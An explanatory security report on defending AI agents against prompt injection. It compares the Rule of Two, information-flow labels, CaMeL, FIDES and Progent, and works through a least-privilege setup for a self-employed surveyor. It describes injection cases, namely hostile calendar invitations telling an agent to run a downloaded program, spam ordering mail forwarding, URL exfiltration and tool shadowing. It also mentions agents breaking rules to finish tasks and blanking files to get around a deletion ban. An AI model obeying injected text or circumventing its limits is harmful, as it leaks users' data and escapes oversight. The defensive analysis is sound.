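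Developers can stop untrusted content from reaching powerful tools by keeping certain tools out of the same session. They can also track where each piece of text came from and check this before the agent acts.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. The third is easy to overlook. Willison counts any tool that can request a web page or load an image as a way to send data out, and even a link the user clicks.

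He notes that vendors promptly fixed most of the attacks reported against their own products, usually by closing the outgoing route. But users who combine tools from different sources through MCP can open a new one, and he thinks vendors can then do nothing to protect them. He also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

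The trifecta describes theft. An agent that reads email and can delete photographs, but has no outgoing route, falls outside it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers that agent by widening the third property. The rule uses three letters:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

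Meta says that until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. A new session starts with an empty conversation. A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three.

Meta illustrates the rule with Email-Bot, an assistant that reads incoming mail, searches the inbox and sends replies. A spam message could contain instructions to collect private mail and forward it to a criminal. The developer can remove A by letting the bot read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, but a trusted sender may forward a stranger's text. Running the bot in a test environment removes B, but the bot then can't manage a real inbox. The developer can instead restrict C, so that the bot writes only to trusted recipients or a person checks each draft. This keeps most of the bot's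 usefulness, but Meta acknowledges that a careless approval can defeat the protection.

### Adding up the tools in a session

The table applies Meta's three properties to four common tools.

| Tool | A: untrusted input | B: sensitive access | C: outside effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar reading | Yes, others can send invitations | Yes | No |
| Web search | Yes | No | Only if it opens addresses the agent writes |
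| Mail sending | No | No | Yes |
| Shell without a sandbox | Yes, it can open downloaded files | Yes | Yes |

The entry for web search depends on whether the tool can also open pages. A plain search sends a few words to a search company, but a tool that opens pages lets the agent put private text into a web address, where the site's owner can read it. Meta therefore suggests a travel assistant open only addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has composed.

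A session has every property that any of its tools has. Calendar reading has properties A and B, and mail sending has property C, so a session with both tools has all three.

| Tools in the session | Union | Within the Rule of Two? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar reading | A, B | Yes |
| Calendar reading and plain web search | A, B | Yes |
| Calendar reading and a search tool that opens any page | A, B, C | No |
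| Calendar reading and mail sending | A, B, C | No |
| Plain web search and mail sending | A, C | Yes |
| Shell without a sandbox | A, B, C | No |

So two tools that seem to be read-only can be enough to leak data, and an unconfined shell breaks the rule by itself. A shell that has no network access and works only on files the user wrote would have only B and C, so it would follow the rule.

### Harm with only two properties

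An agent with plain web search and mail sending satisfies the rule, but a hostile page could still lead it to send a fraudulent message from the user's account. The agent needs no private data for this, because the page can supply the recipient and the text. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison welcomed the rule because it covers changes as well as leaks, but on reflection he objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". He also conceded that an exception for this pair would make the rule less simple. In the accompanying text, Meta claims only that the rule avoids the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection, which is a weaker claim than the diagram makes.

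An agent that can access sensitive data (B) and change things or communicate externally (C) can do harm without an attacker. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reading tool can bring a secret into the conversation and an ordinary message can then leak it. Meta says its Agents Rule of Two does not cover such mistakes. If an agent only processes untrusted content (A) and accesses sensitive data (B), a planted email can still falsify its summary, and the user may act on it, for example by paying the wrong account.

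Meta allows an agent to do web research and then open internal systems, provided it permanently loses its ability to communicate before opening them. Gaire and colleagues warn that malicious text can also persist from one session to the next through shared files. If an agent saves its research notes and reads them again in a new session, it is again processing untrusted content (property A), even without a web tool.

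The rule is also imprecise, because it counts a session as exposed once calendar reading is on, even if the user wrote every entry. More precise decisions require information about each entry.

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each tool call. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this older technique to agents. An integrity label records who could have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. The labels can list individual people or, in the simplest version, just mark data as trusted or untrusted and as public or secret.

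Suppose a heating firm adds a boiler inspection to the user's calendar, where the user, the landlord and the firm can all see it. Let W be everyone who could have written text that influenced an action, and T the people whose instructions the agent may follow, here only the user. Let R be the recipients of a message, and S the people allowed to read what it contains. The two rules are then:

- **Integrity:** allow an action with real consequences only if W ⊆ T, meaning that everyone in W is also in T.
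- **Confidentiality:** allow a message only if R ⊆ S, meaning that every recipient may already read its contents.

Once the agent has read the event, W contains the firm as well as the user.

| What the agent proposes next | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Run a command on the computer | Fails | Doesn't apply |
| Email the inspection time to the landlord | Fails | Passes |
| Email the inspection time to a friend | Fails | Fails |

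The command fails whether or not the event contains an attack, because the system doesn't judge the text. For tools that send information, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a call that passes either rule, so the message to the landlord would go out. Hostile text in the event could have caused the message, but it could not have added anything the landlord wasn't allowed to know.

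The user can still share the event's time with a friend. If the user originally asked the agent to email the time to her, the agent can choose that action before it opens the event, while only the user's words have influenced the agent. The call then passes the integrity rule, and the system treats the disclosure as deliberate.

#### How labels spread

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result has all the possible writers of both but only the readers they have in common. Suppose the agent also reads a medical note that only the user may see. The event's readers are {user, landlord, firm}, so only the user may read anything based on both the event and the note. Under the confidentiality rule, the agent could then no longer send the landlord even the inspection time.

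This is stricter than necessary, because the message might not draw on the note. But nobody can reliably tell which parts of a conversation influenced a language model's output, so Costa and colleagues give the output the combined label of everything the model has read. An agent that works for an hour in one conversation may end up with permission to do very little.

#### When a person may lift a label

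Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a piece of untrusted data, which relabels it as trusted before the agent opens it. Their example is an email with a to-do list of ten items, each requiring a consequential action. By endorsing the email, the user makes one decision instead of approving ten separate calls.

That decision covers everything in the email, including text the user cannot see. Endorsement is reasonable for a short message that the app displays in full, but risky for a long PDF from a stranger. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to offer a similar general permission to treat private data as public. Whether someone should receive a private fact depends on the situation, so the user must approve each disclosure separately.

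#### What the labels guarantee

If the labels and policies are correct, the system blocks every forbidden call, however persuasive the injected text is. Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy, meaning that secret data doesn't flow directly into places an outsider can read. But an outsider may still learn something from what the agent does. For example, if an agent accepts invitations only when its user is free, each refusal reveals a little about the user's calendar.

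The proof also assumes that the tools and their descriptions are trustworthy. A malicious email server could still copy every message to its developer, as postmark-mcp did. Someone also has to assign the labels, and Michael and Roesner found that systems of this kind often let users label their own requests but not outside data or tools.

### Separating the planner from the reader

Labels spread less if the model that chooses actions never sees untrusted text. Willison proposed such a design, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. One model, the planner, works from the user's request and can call tools. A second, usually called the quarantined model, processes untrusted text and has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable that the planner can pass to a tool but cannot read.

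In the boiler example, the planner decides to fetch the landlord's email, have the reader extract the date, and create a calendar entry from the result. If the email says to forward the user's bank statements, the reader may try to obey, but it has no tool for forwarding them. The attacker can still put a wrong date in the calendar. Costa and colleagues point out that a hostile email could also make the reader return an empty summary.

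#### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues turned this pattern into a system called CaMeL in 2025. Its planner writes the whole plan as a short Python program. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), a custom interpreter runs the program, records where each value came from and applies security rules before every tool call. These rules matter because even when the plan is sound, untrusted text can corrupt the values in it, for instance by replacing a recipient's address.

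*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks that most researchers in this area use. Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. The same paper calls CaMeL's performance "comparable" to that of an unprotected agent, while Kolluri and colleagues put the loss for designs such as CaMeL and FIDES at up to 30%. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to groups of agents, calls the loss "comparatively modest" and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

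#### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES around the label rules. It seals a tool's result in a variable only if reading the result would make the conversation less trusted. The planner can open a variable when necessary, but its later actions are then more tightly restricted. According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL has no such option, because its plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

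In AgentDojo, an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o carried out 152 injected tasks, after Costa and colleagues excluded cases the benchmark had misclassified. FIDES carried out 21 with its label checks off and none with them on. A simpler defence, in which a model discards unneeded tools at the start, let through 20.

The protection was expensive. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

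| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary, label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than the basic agent, but both had the same checks. An ordinary agent with no checks completed about 84% of tasks, taking a simple average of the four columns, while FIDES completed about 50%. Part of the loss came from GPT-4o's errors in handling variables. With o1, a stronger OpenAI model of the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o.

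#### Restricting the reader's answers by type

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the planner see some of the reader's findings. The reader may return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers, or a choice from a list the developer wrote in advance, but not free text. A number or a "yes" cannot contain a new instruction, so the planner can safely base its next step on it.

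For a shopping agent, the reader gives each customer review two scores, such as a rating from 0 to 10 for how strongly the review supports the product. For an agent that repairs software, the reader reports the file, the line number and the kind of bug. Without any information from the bug reports, the planner would have to guess what was wrong.

Jacob and colleagues report that attack success fell to zero in three case studies: shopping, calendar scheduling and bug fixing. They describe the agents' remaining usefulness as "strong, non-trivial". The guarantee covers injected instructions but not lies, which they exclude from their threat model, so a dishonest seller could still write a glowing review that earns a 10. Developers also need to choose the list of options carefully. Costa and colleagues suggest a similar menu for email that includes scheduling a meeting, sending an out-of-office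 reply and forwarding the message, but an attacker who can fool the model reading the email could get it to choose "forward".

#### Progent

*Progent* (2025) restricts an agent's tool calls without changing the agent's design. Its policy language specifies what each tool may do, and ordinary code enforces the rules without consulting a model. A rule could limit outgoing mail to one address, as a tool-filtering proxy can, but Progent can also write and update rules for the task at hand. In its AgentDojo tests, developers' general rules allowed harmless reading tools everywhere, and GPT-4o generated the more specific rules. Progent therefore guarantees only that the agent stays within the rules, and a model may have written a bad one.

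When a task needs more access, Progent can ask for approval to widen the policy. The tests assumed a careless user who always approved, which is realistic given how people answer approval prompts. According to Michael and Roesner, users can also choose among three responses to a broken rule.

### The newest results

Recent comparisons suggest that AgentDojo's standard attacks no longer distinguish good defences from poor ones. *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent, using hand-written rules, with a newer system on the same model, and neither let an attack succeed. Under attack, the agent with Progent completed 59.7% of banking tasks and 88.5% of office tasks, compared with 58.8% and 86.7% for the newer system. In a harsher test simulating a completely compromised model, four of the newer system's failures occurred because its policy had no rule about a particular pair of tools.

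In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models with no added defence resisted all 20 attempts at this kind of attack in a banking test. A strict list of permitted payees could not improve on that result, and it reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to someone new. Twenty attempts with a well-known attack are weak evidence that the models are safe. Kolluri and colleagues cite 2025 research in which attackers defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time and got past 12 others with similar ease.

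AgentDojo's benchmark score can also omit harm. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into automatic checks on tool calls. Without the checks, between 44% and 71% of attacks succeeded in the banking and Slack tests. With them, the harmful actions that AgentDojo counts occurred only in the travel tests, at rates of 0.7% for one model and 1.4% for the other. In one of these cases, an injected instruction created a calendar event because the automatic check was weaker than the written rule. In another, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named, which no rule forbade. The score did not include payments that attackers diverted to payees the user already knew, or nine cases in which one model carried out deletions an attacker had ordered.

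Millstone and colleagues tested a different kind of boundary, which removes protected records and fields before the agent sees them. All four authors work at Redpanda, a software company that runs its own version of the system. In simulated business software, the boundary cut the share of trials with a leak or a forbidden action from 57.6% to 0.2%. The share in which the agent did what the user asked also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. Without the boundary, the agent had completed some of the lost tasks only by breaking the rules. The share of tasks completed safely rose by 21.8 percentage points (95% interval 9.5 to 35.2). Four answers still contained a protected value, which the agent had worked out from other information.

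#### Counting approvals as a cost

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on FIDES, think the usual comparison makes these designs look worse than they are, because it sets a protected agent that gets no human help against an unprotected one that acts freely. In practice, many agents ask the user before each consequential action. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without needing an approval, while FIDES completed 50.1%.

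The paper's own agent, PRUDENTIA, extends the FIDES design by giving the planner the rules for which calls require approval and making it justify opening a variable. It completed 59.1% of tasks without an approval. On a newer model, o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across all completed tasks) and completed almost as many tasks (73.2% versus 75.7%).

This is a good argument for label checks if the alternative is constant prompting. It is less persuasive now that an automated reviewer can replace most prompts, because the reviewer also saves the user's time, though it offers no guarantee. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the user approves every legitimate action and stops every harmful one. Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, so a PRUDENTIA user would probably still let some attacks through, despite seeing fewer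 prompts.

### When outside text has to decide the action

People often want an agent for work that depends on other people's messages, such as paying a bill or sending a report that a colleague has requested by email. A planner that cannot read those messages cannot do this work. Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks and found that the right action depended on the content of retrieved data in only 5% of office tasks and 10% of travel tasks, but in about 43% of Slack tasks and 44% of banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked most of these as intended. Researchers invented the tasks, so the proportions in a real household may be quite different, but the objection clearly applies to a lot of useful work.

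Developers can split some of these tasks. In FIDES, for example, the planner queries the reader about whether an email contains a meeting request and receives only "yes" or "no". If yes, the reader extracts the time and guests into a sealed variable, and the planner creates the event from it. A hostile email can cause an unwanted meeting but not a shell command. This works whenever the developer knows the possible actions in advance and would accept an outsider choosing among them.

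Paying a bill is harder to split, because the amount and the account number have to come from the bill. Both are numbers, so they would pass a type check even if the account belonged to a thief. But the user can confirm the payment by comparing the payee and amount in the prompt with the bill. Most households rarely pay a new payee, so confirming those payments takes little effort.

Open-ended instructions are the hardest case. A user who asks the agent to work through a shared checklist can't list the possible actions in advance, and converting the checklist to numbers would remove the instructions the agent needs. The user can either read the checklist and endorse it or approve each action separately. By choosing between these options, PRUDENTIA reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 2.5 on tasks that depend on outside data. Neither option protects a user who doesn't read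 carefully, so the agent's access still determines how much harm an attack can do in such tasks.

A planner may also make a bad decision while following the labels. One banking task told the agent to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had sealed the transactions' descriptions because outsiders could have written them. The agent saw a large amount, judged it suspicious and changed the password without opening the description. No untrusted text had influenced the decision, so the checks allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

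Few desktop users can choose any of these designs today, because commercial agents rely mainly on approval prompts and automated reviewers. Michael and Roesner point out that CaMeL and FIDES also build their security rules into the system, so a user with unusual needs could not adjust them. Willison similarly thought two earlier papers on secure designs were useful to developers but no help to people who mix and match their own tools. Those people can still choose which connectors and local tools to switch on in the same session.

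## A least-privilege setup worked through

Suppose a self-employed building surveyor wants an agent to read her mail and calendar, draft replies to clients, edit the inspection reports in one folder, and occasionally run a script that turns meter readings into charts. It is safer to split this work between two profiles, each with its own tools, credentials and conversations, than to give one agent access to everything and approve its actions as they come up. The correspondence profile, which reads what outsiders send her, has no shell. The reports profile can run scripts but can't reach her online accounts.

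### The permissions

The surveyor handles extension updates herself, so neither profile can install one.

| Capability | Identity | Scope | Runs in | Network | Expires | Is she asked? | Log entry | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence: read mail | Token for her mailbox | Read only | Web app | Mail service only | Token after an hour, grant at monthly review | No | Message IDs, time | Revoke the token; a leak is permanent |
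| Correspondence: read calendar | Separate account for the agent | One shared calendar, read only | Web app | Calendar service only | When she stops sharing | No | Event IDs, time | Stop sharing; a leak is permanent |
| Correspondence: draft replies | None needed | Text in the conversation | Web app | None | End of session | She reads and sends each reply | Draft, IDs of messages used | Discard it before sending |
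| Reports: edit files | Separate local account | One folder, no deletion | Virtual machine | Model company only | End of session | Once, to review all changes | File names, hashes before and after | Restore from backup |
| Reports: run a script | Separate local account | Saved scripts, on a copy of the folder | Virtual machine | None | End of the run | Before each run | Script's hash, files changed | Discard the copy |
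| Surveyor only: update an extension | Her administrator account | One pinned version | Outside both profiles | Download only | At the next approved version | She starts it | Version, hash, date | Reinstall the old version |

Gmail's scope for drafting also permits sending, so the correspondence profile doesn't include it. The agent writes each reply in the conversation, and she copies it into her mail program. A company could instead use a filtering proxy to withhold the sending tool. Metere set up Enclawed this way for Gmail, with a short list of reading and drafting tools. In his test, the host refused a request for a tool called "delete_everything" before anything reached the network.

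The scripts are in a folder that the agent can read but not change. Otherwise it could rewrite an approved script and run the new version under the old name.

The reports profile runs entirely inside the virtual machine, including its extensions, because some products run extensions outside it with the user's full rights. The agent still has to contact the servers of the company that runs its model. A filter should allow only her own session's requests to those servers, because PromptArmor's attack on Claude Cowork used the same kind of connection to upload a victim's file.

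She chooses the profile by opening it, and the agent cannot switch profiles. Millstone and colleagues take the same precaution by having the platform attach the agent's identity to each call. An agent that could state its own identity might escape the narrower rules written for it.

When a client emails meter readings, she saves the file and moves it to the reports folder herself. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, also recommends using separate agents for different functions and strictly controlling what passes between them. A table of numbers is safer to move than a long document because it has less room for instructions.

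The correspondence profile satisfies Meta's Rule of Two, since it reads untrusted content and private data but cannot change anything or send messages. The reports profile also satisfies the rule while she works only on her own files. Once she adds a client's document, the profile has all three of Meta's properties, because it can read untrusted text, open confidential reports and change files, so her review of the changes matters most in those sessions.

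### Three events replayed

#### A hostile invitation

An outsider sends her an invitation whose description tells the agent to download a program and run it, as in the calendar attack on Claude. When she asks for a summary of her week, the agent reads the description while running under the correspondence profile.

The first safeguard is the list of permitted tools, which includes nothing that can run a command. The app also has to refuse calls to unlisted tools, since Millstone and colleagues warn that a tool hidden from the model may still be callable. If the model calls one anyway, the log should record the refusal. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's NCSC, David C recommends watching for failed calls because attackers will probably have to refine an attack before it works.

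He also endorses a simple rule for choosing the tools, which came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger who sends an invitation has no right to run programs on her computer, so an agent reading the invitation shouldn't have that right either. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from reading her other mail at the same time. The correspondence profile doesn't go that far, because she wants the agent to compare messages.

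The tool list could fail if the vendor added a code tool to the web app and turned it on by default. The code would run on the vendor's servers, where it couldn't open files on her computer. It could still leak mail from the conversation if the vendor gave it internet access.

Some harm is possible even if every control works. The invitation could make the agent report the wrong time for a meeting, or add a fraudulent link to a reply. If the surveyor doesn't read the draft carefully, her client will receive the link from her real address. Del Rosario and colleagues give the similar example of an agent that follows its plan exactly but emails an attacker's text to a chief executive. The surveyor's agent could also show her a link that contains private details, which would reach the attacker if she clicked it.

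#### A mistaken mass deletion

The surveyor asks the agent in the reports profile to clear out old drafts for one building. The agent misunderstands and tries to delete every file with "draft" in its name, including the only copies of several unfinished reports.

The ban on deletion first stops the agent from removing the files. The agent may try to finish another way, such as by replacing each file with an empty one, which the folder's permissions allow. The list of changes at the end of the session would then show dozens of altered files when she expected a few. If she overlooks that, she can restore the folder from a backup that the reports profile cannot reach.

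She could still lose any work done since the last backup. A smaller mistake, such as one wrong measurement in a long report, is more dangerous in practice because it won't stand out in a list of changed files, and she might send the report to a client before anyone notices.

Her mailbox is safe from this kind of mistake because neither profile has a token that can delete mail. With one agent and a broad token, a request to "clear out the old drafts" could have affected both places.

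#### A harmful extension update

The reports profile uses an extension that formats tables. Its developer releases a version that also copies every report to an outside server, much as postmark-mcp copied emails.

Because the extension's version is pinned, nothing changes until she approves the update. That gives other people time to discover the problem, but she can't judge the code herself and will probably approve it eventually. If she does, the virtual machine limits the damage. The extension can open the reports, but it can't connect to the outside server or read her other files.

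It could still alter the reports or copy details from one client's report into another's. She would then send those details out herself when she emailed the finished report. If her product runs extensions outside the virtual machine, pinning is the only one of these limits that applies.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes an access-control rule that requires applications to declare the access they need at installation. The organisation must block any other access and approve later changes to what an application can access. This would catch a table formatter that began requesting network access, but it wouldn't have caught postmark-mcp, which needed no new access to copy emails.

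An update can also interfere with other tools. Metere describes tool-name shadowing, in which a malicious server registers a tool under a legitimate tool's name and receives calls meant for the legitimate one. The surveyor's app should therefore pin each tool to its server as well as pin the extension's version.

### Approval prompts in a sample day

The next table uses invented figures. It compares the two profiles with a single agent that asks before every action.

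| Activity | Times that day | Prompts with one agent | Decisions with two profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read mail | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Read calendar | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Save a draft reply | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Edit a report | 14 | 14 | 2 |
| Run a script | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Move a client's file to the reports folder | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **53** | **50** | **7** |

For each of the two decisions about edits, she has to review all the changes in a session, which takes longer than clicking "Allow". She also has to read the eight replies before sending them, but she should do that in either setup.

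Most of the reduction in prompts comes from letting the agent read without asking. Prompts about reading gave her little protection, because she couldn't know whether a message was hostile before the agent opened it. Someone who already uses an automated reviewer would see a much smaller reduction, and for them the two profiles would mainly help by limiting damage.

### Comparison with official guidance

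The surveyor's setup matches much of the published guidance, although most of that guidance is written for organisations. Four NIST controls are especially relevant. The descriptions of AC-4 and AC-6 follow Dispel's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 Controls*, a condensed copy of NIST's catalogue.

| NIST control | Requirement in brief | In the surveyor's setup |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3, access enforcement | Enforce the approved permissions | The mail service checks the token, and the virtual machine limits the folder |
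| AC-4, information flow | Control how information moves within and between systems | Client files reach the reports profile only when she moves them |
| AC-6, least privilege | Allow only authorised access, including for programs acting for a user | Read-only accounts, one folder, no deletion |
| AU-2, event logging | Define the events to log | Tool calls, refusals and changes to permissions |

AC-4 is the control most obviously missing in the calendar attack on Claude. The access checks that AC-3 requires all worked, but nothing controlled the flow of text from the calendar to the shell.

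NIST has not finished adapting the catalogue to agents. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, renamed in October 2026, still lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. NIST's January 2026 outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, puts the agent volume last in a series that NIST plans to complete in 2027.

In December 2025, the security organisation OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks specific to agents, with contributions from more than 100 experts and practitioners (OWASP, 2025). According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, the risks include goal hijacking, misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of inherited credentials, and compromised components. The hostile invitation is an example of goal hijacking, the mass deletion is an example of tool misuse, and the extension update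 is an example of a compromised component. Security vendor Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* highlights OWASP's principle of "least agency", which extends least privilege to autonomy. An agent should get only as much freedom to act alone as its task requires. The surveyor could apply this by running her chart script herself, since it does the same thing every time.

MCP's rules cover narrow scopes and tying tokens to particular servers, but leave several decisions to the app. According to Metere, MCP doesn't settle whether a host should use a particular server, how sensitive the data it sends there may be, or which of the server's tools are off limits, and it has no standard record of these decisions. The surveyor has to fill these gaps through her choice of connectors, her tool lists and her own log.

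#### Where the guidance disagrees

The six agencies agree with most of this setup, but they also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Clients' correspondence is hard to describe as non-sensitive, so a strict reading of that advice would rule out the correspondence profile, however well the surveyor limited it. David C is more flexible, but he also says a task may not suit a language model if its owner can't tolerate the remaining risk. The surveyor could reasonably accept the risk for routine appointments and keep a separate mailbox for legal disputes.

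The guidance also differs in how much it relies on people. The agencies want human approval for actions where a mistake could have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. They specify that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when to ask. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend approval for critical or irreversible actions, and MCP recommends that a person be able to deny tool calls. David C puts more weight on fixed limits that don't depend on a model, and doesn't include human approval among his recommended steps.

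The evidence favours David C's emphasis, since the fixed limits tested by Uppala and by Millstone and colleagues were far better at refusing dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers were. Millstone and colleagues also designed a system that holds a call until someone approves it through a channel the agent cannot read or forge, and automatically refuses the call if nobody answers. They didn't test how well it works with real approvers.

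The official documents report no experiments on their advice. The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". Their advice on logs, regular reviews and incident drills is sensible, standard security practice, but it has not been shown to reduce attacks on agents.

### Keeping an inventory of permissions

Permissions accumulate because granting one helps with an immediate task, while removing it helps with nothing the user is doing at the time. The surveyor needs a list of what she has granted, with the date, the reason, when the agent last used it and where to revoke it. She has to check several places:

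- The account settings of each online service, which show the apps that hold tokens.
- The agent's own settings, which hold its connectors, extensions and allow-rules.
- Folder permissions, including any that survive in old sessions, as they did in Claude Cowork.
- Settings files for local tools, which may contain keys that never expire.

NIST requires organisations to review accounts regularly and to tell account managers when an account is no longer needed, but lets each organisation choose how often to review. For one person, once a month is reasonable. At each review, she can remove any access the agent hasn't used since the last one. If she needs it later, she can grant it again in a minute or two, with a current reason.

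Some unused permissions are easy to miss because they belong to a connector she does use. If the agent reads her calendar every day but hasn't created an event for months, she should replace the calendar token with a read-only one. Removing a connector she never uses is simpler, but it may reduce the risk less.

### Logs the agent cannot alter

A log helps her work out what happened, provided the agent can't change it. The six agencies describe an update agent whose user asks it to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has write access to the whole file system. The agencies recommend isolating agents so they can't write to logs, and requiring a person to approve any request to delete records.

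The program that enforces the permissions should write the log, since it sees every call and the agent can't rewrite its account afterwards. Enclawed does this and also chains the entries together with hashes. In a typical chain, each new hash depends on the previous one:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, contents of entry n)

H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. This can reveal tampering but can't prevent it. Someone with write access to the whole log could alter an entry and recalculate the hashes from there on, or delete the most recent entries. To detect this, the surveyor would need to keep a copy of the latest hash somewhere the agent can't reach.

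The surveyor has to compromise on what to record. David C suggests possibly keeping the model's full input and output, which would make it easier to find the sentence that caused an attack but would also create a second copy of her clients' private mail. Message IDs are safer to store, but they don't help if the hostile message is gone. The agencies warn that detailed agent logs become very large and repetitive. With about 50 tool calls a day, she could look through a list of refusals and changed files in a few minutes.

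Separate identities make the log more useful because she can more easily tell the agent's changes from her own. But a recognised identity doesn't prove that an action was legitimate. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an attacker approves payments through a procurement agent, and the records look normal because they carry the agent's trusted name. Each log entry should therefore also identify the request the agent was working on.

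### Practising revocation

The surveyor may need to cut off the agent quickly, and she shouldn't have to learn how during an attack. A drill for the mail connector could go like this:

1. She asks the agent to find a harmless message, to confirm that it has access.
2. She revokes the token in the mail service's account settings and notes the time.
3. She repeats the request every few minutes until it fails.
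4. She waits until the access token would normally have expired and tries again, in case the app can still get a new one.
5. She tries an old session and any other device where she uses the agent.
6. She reconnects with the same read-only scope and updates her inventory.

The delay in step 3 is how long an attacker could keep using the connector after she reacted. NIST notes that some systems apply a revocation only at the next attempt to use the access, while others can apply it immediately. Some online services also accept an access token until it expires, even after the user disconnects the app. If the delay is an hour, disconnecting won't stop a theft already in progress, so she should find out whether the service offers a faster way to end all sessions.

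She should also restore one report from the backup and reinstall the previous version of an extension. Many people discover that a backup is incomplete only when they need it. The agencies recommend that organisations practise detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.

### What it costs

An experienced user might set up the two profiles in an afternoon, and the monthly review and drill might take half an hour. These are rough estimates, and someone who has never used a virtual machine could need much longer. On the sample day, copying eight replies and moving three files would add perhaps five minutes.

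The blocked tasks may be more annoying. The correspondence profile can't accept an invitation, unsubscribe her from a newsletter or put an attachment into a report. The reports profile can't look up current energy prices while making a chart. Her setup is too specific for published results to predict how often this would matter. In Millstone and colleagues' tests, though, limits outside the agent cut the share of requests it fulfilled by almost a quarter.

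She will be tempted to fix each inconvenience with another permission. Some additions are fairly safe, such as giving the reports profile a daily file of energy prices that a separate program downloads. Adding the mail connector to that profile would save her three file transfers a day, but would again let a client's email influence an agent that has shell access.

### Without an administrator

Most individuals don't have a filtering proxy, a central list of approved extensions or a tamper-evident log. They can still get much of the protection by splitting their work between two ordinary products. The surveyor could read mail and calendar in a web assistant and edit reports in a desktop agent that has access to one folder and no connectors. If both products come from the same vendor, she should check whether connectors carry over from one to the other. If they do, she may need a second account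 or another vendor's product.

In the web assistant, she should choose read-only access where the service offers it and set the sending and deleting tools to "Blocked". "Needs approval" is less dependable because the app may still act without asking. She should also turn off web browsing and code tools in conversations about her mail.

On her computer, she can choose a desktop agent that runs commands in a virtual machine by default and give it a folder with no client correspondence or passwords. She can back up to a drive that she unplugs afterwards. Extensions from a vendor's directory may update automatically, and she may have no way to pin them, so it is safer to install very few.

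The surveyor will not have a proper log, so she will have to rely on the app's history and the online services' activity records. Metere thinks that a lone user may be able to accept the risk of an unprotected connection, but that a bank or hospital cannot, partly because it could not prove what had happened. If the agent leaked her clients' correspondence, they might disagree that the risk was hers to accept. If she has time for only one change, she should keep her mail and calendar away from any agent that can run commands on her computer.
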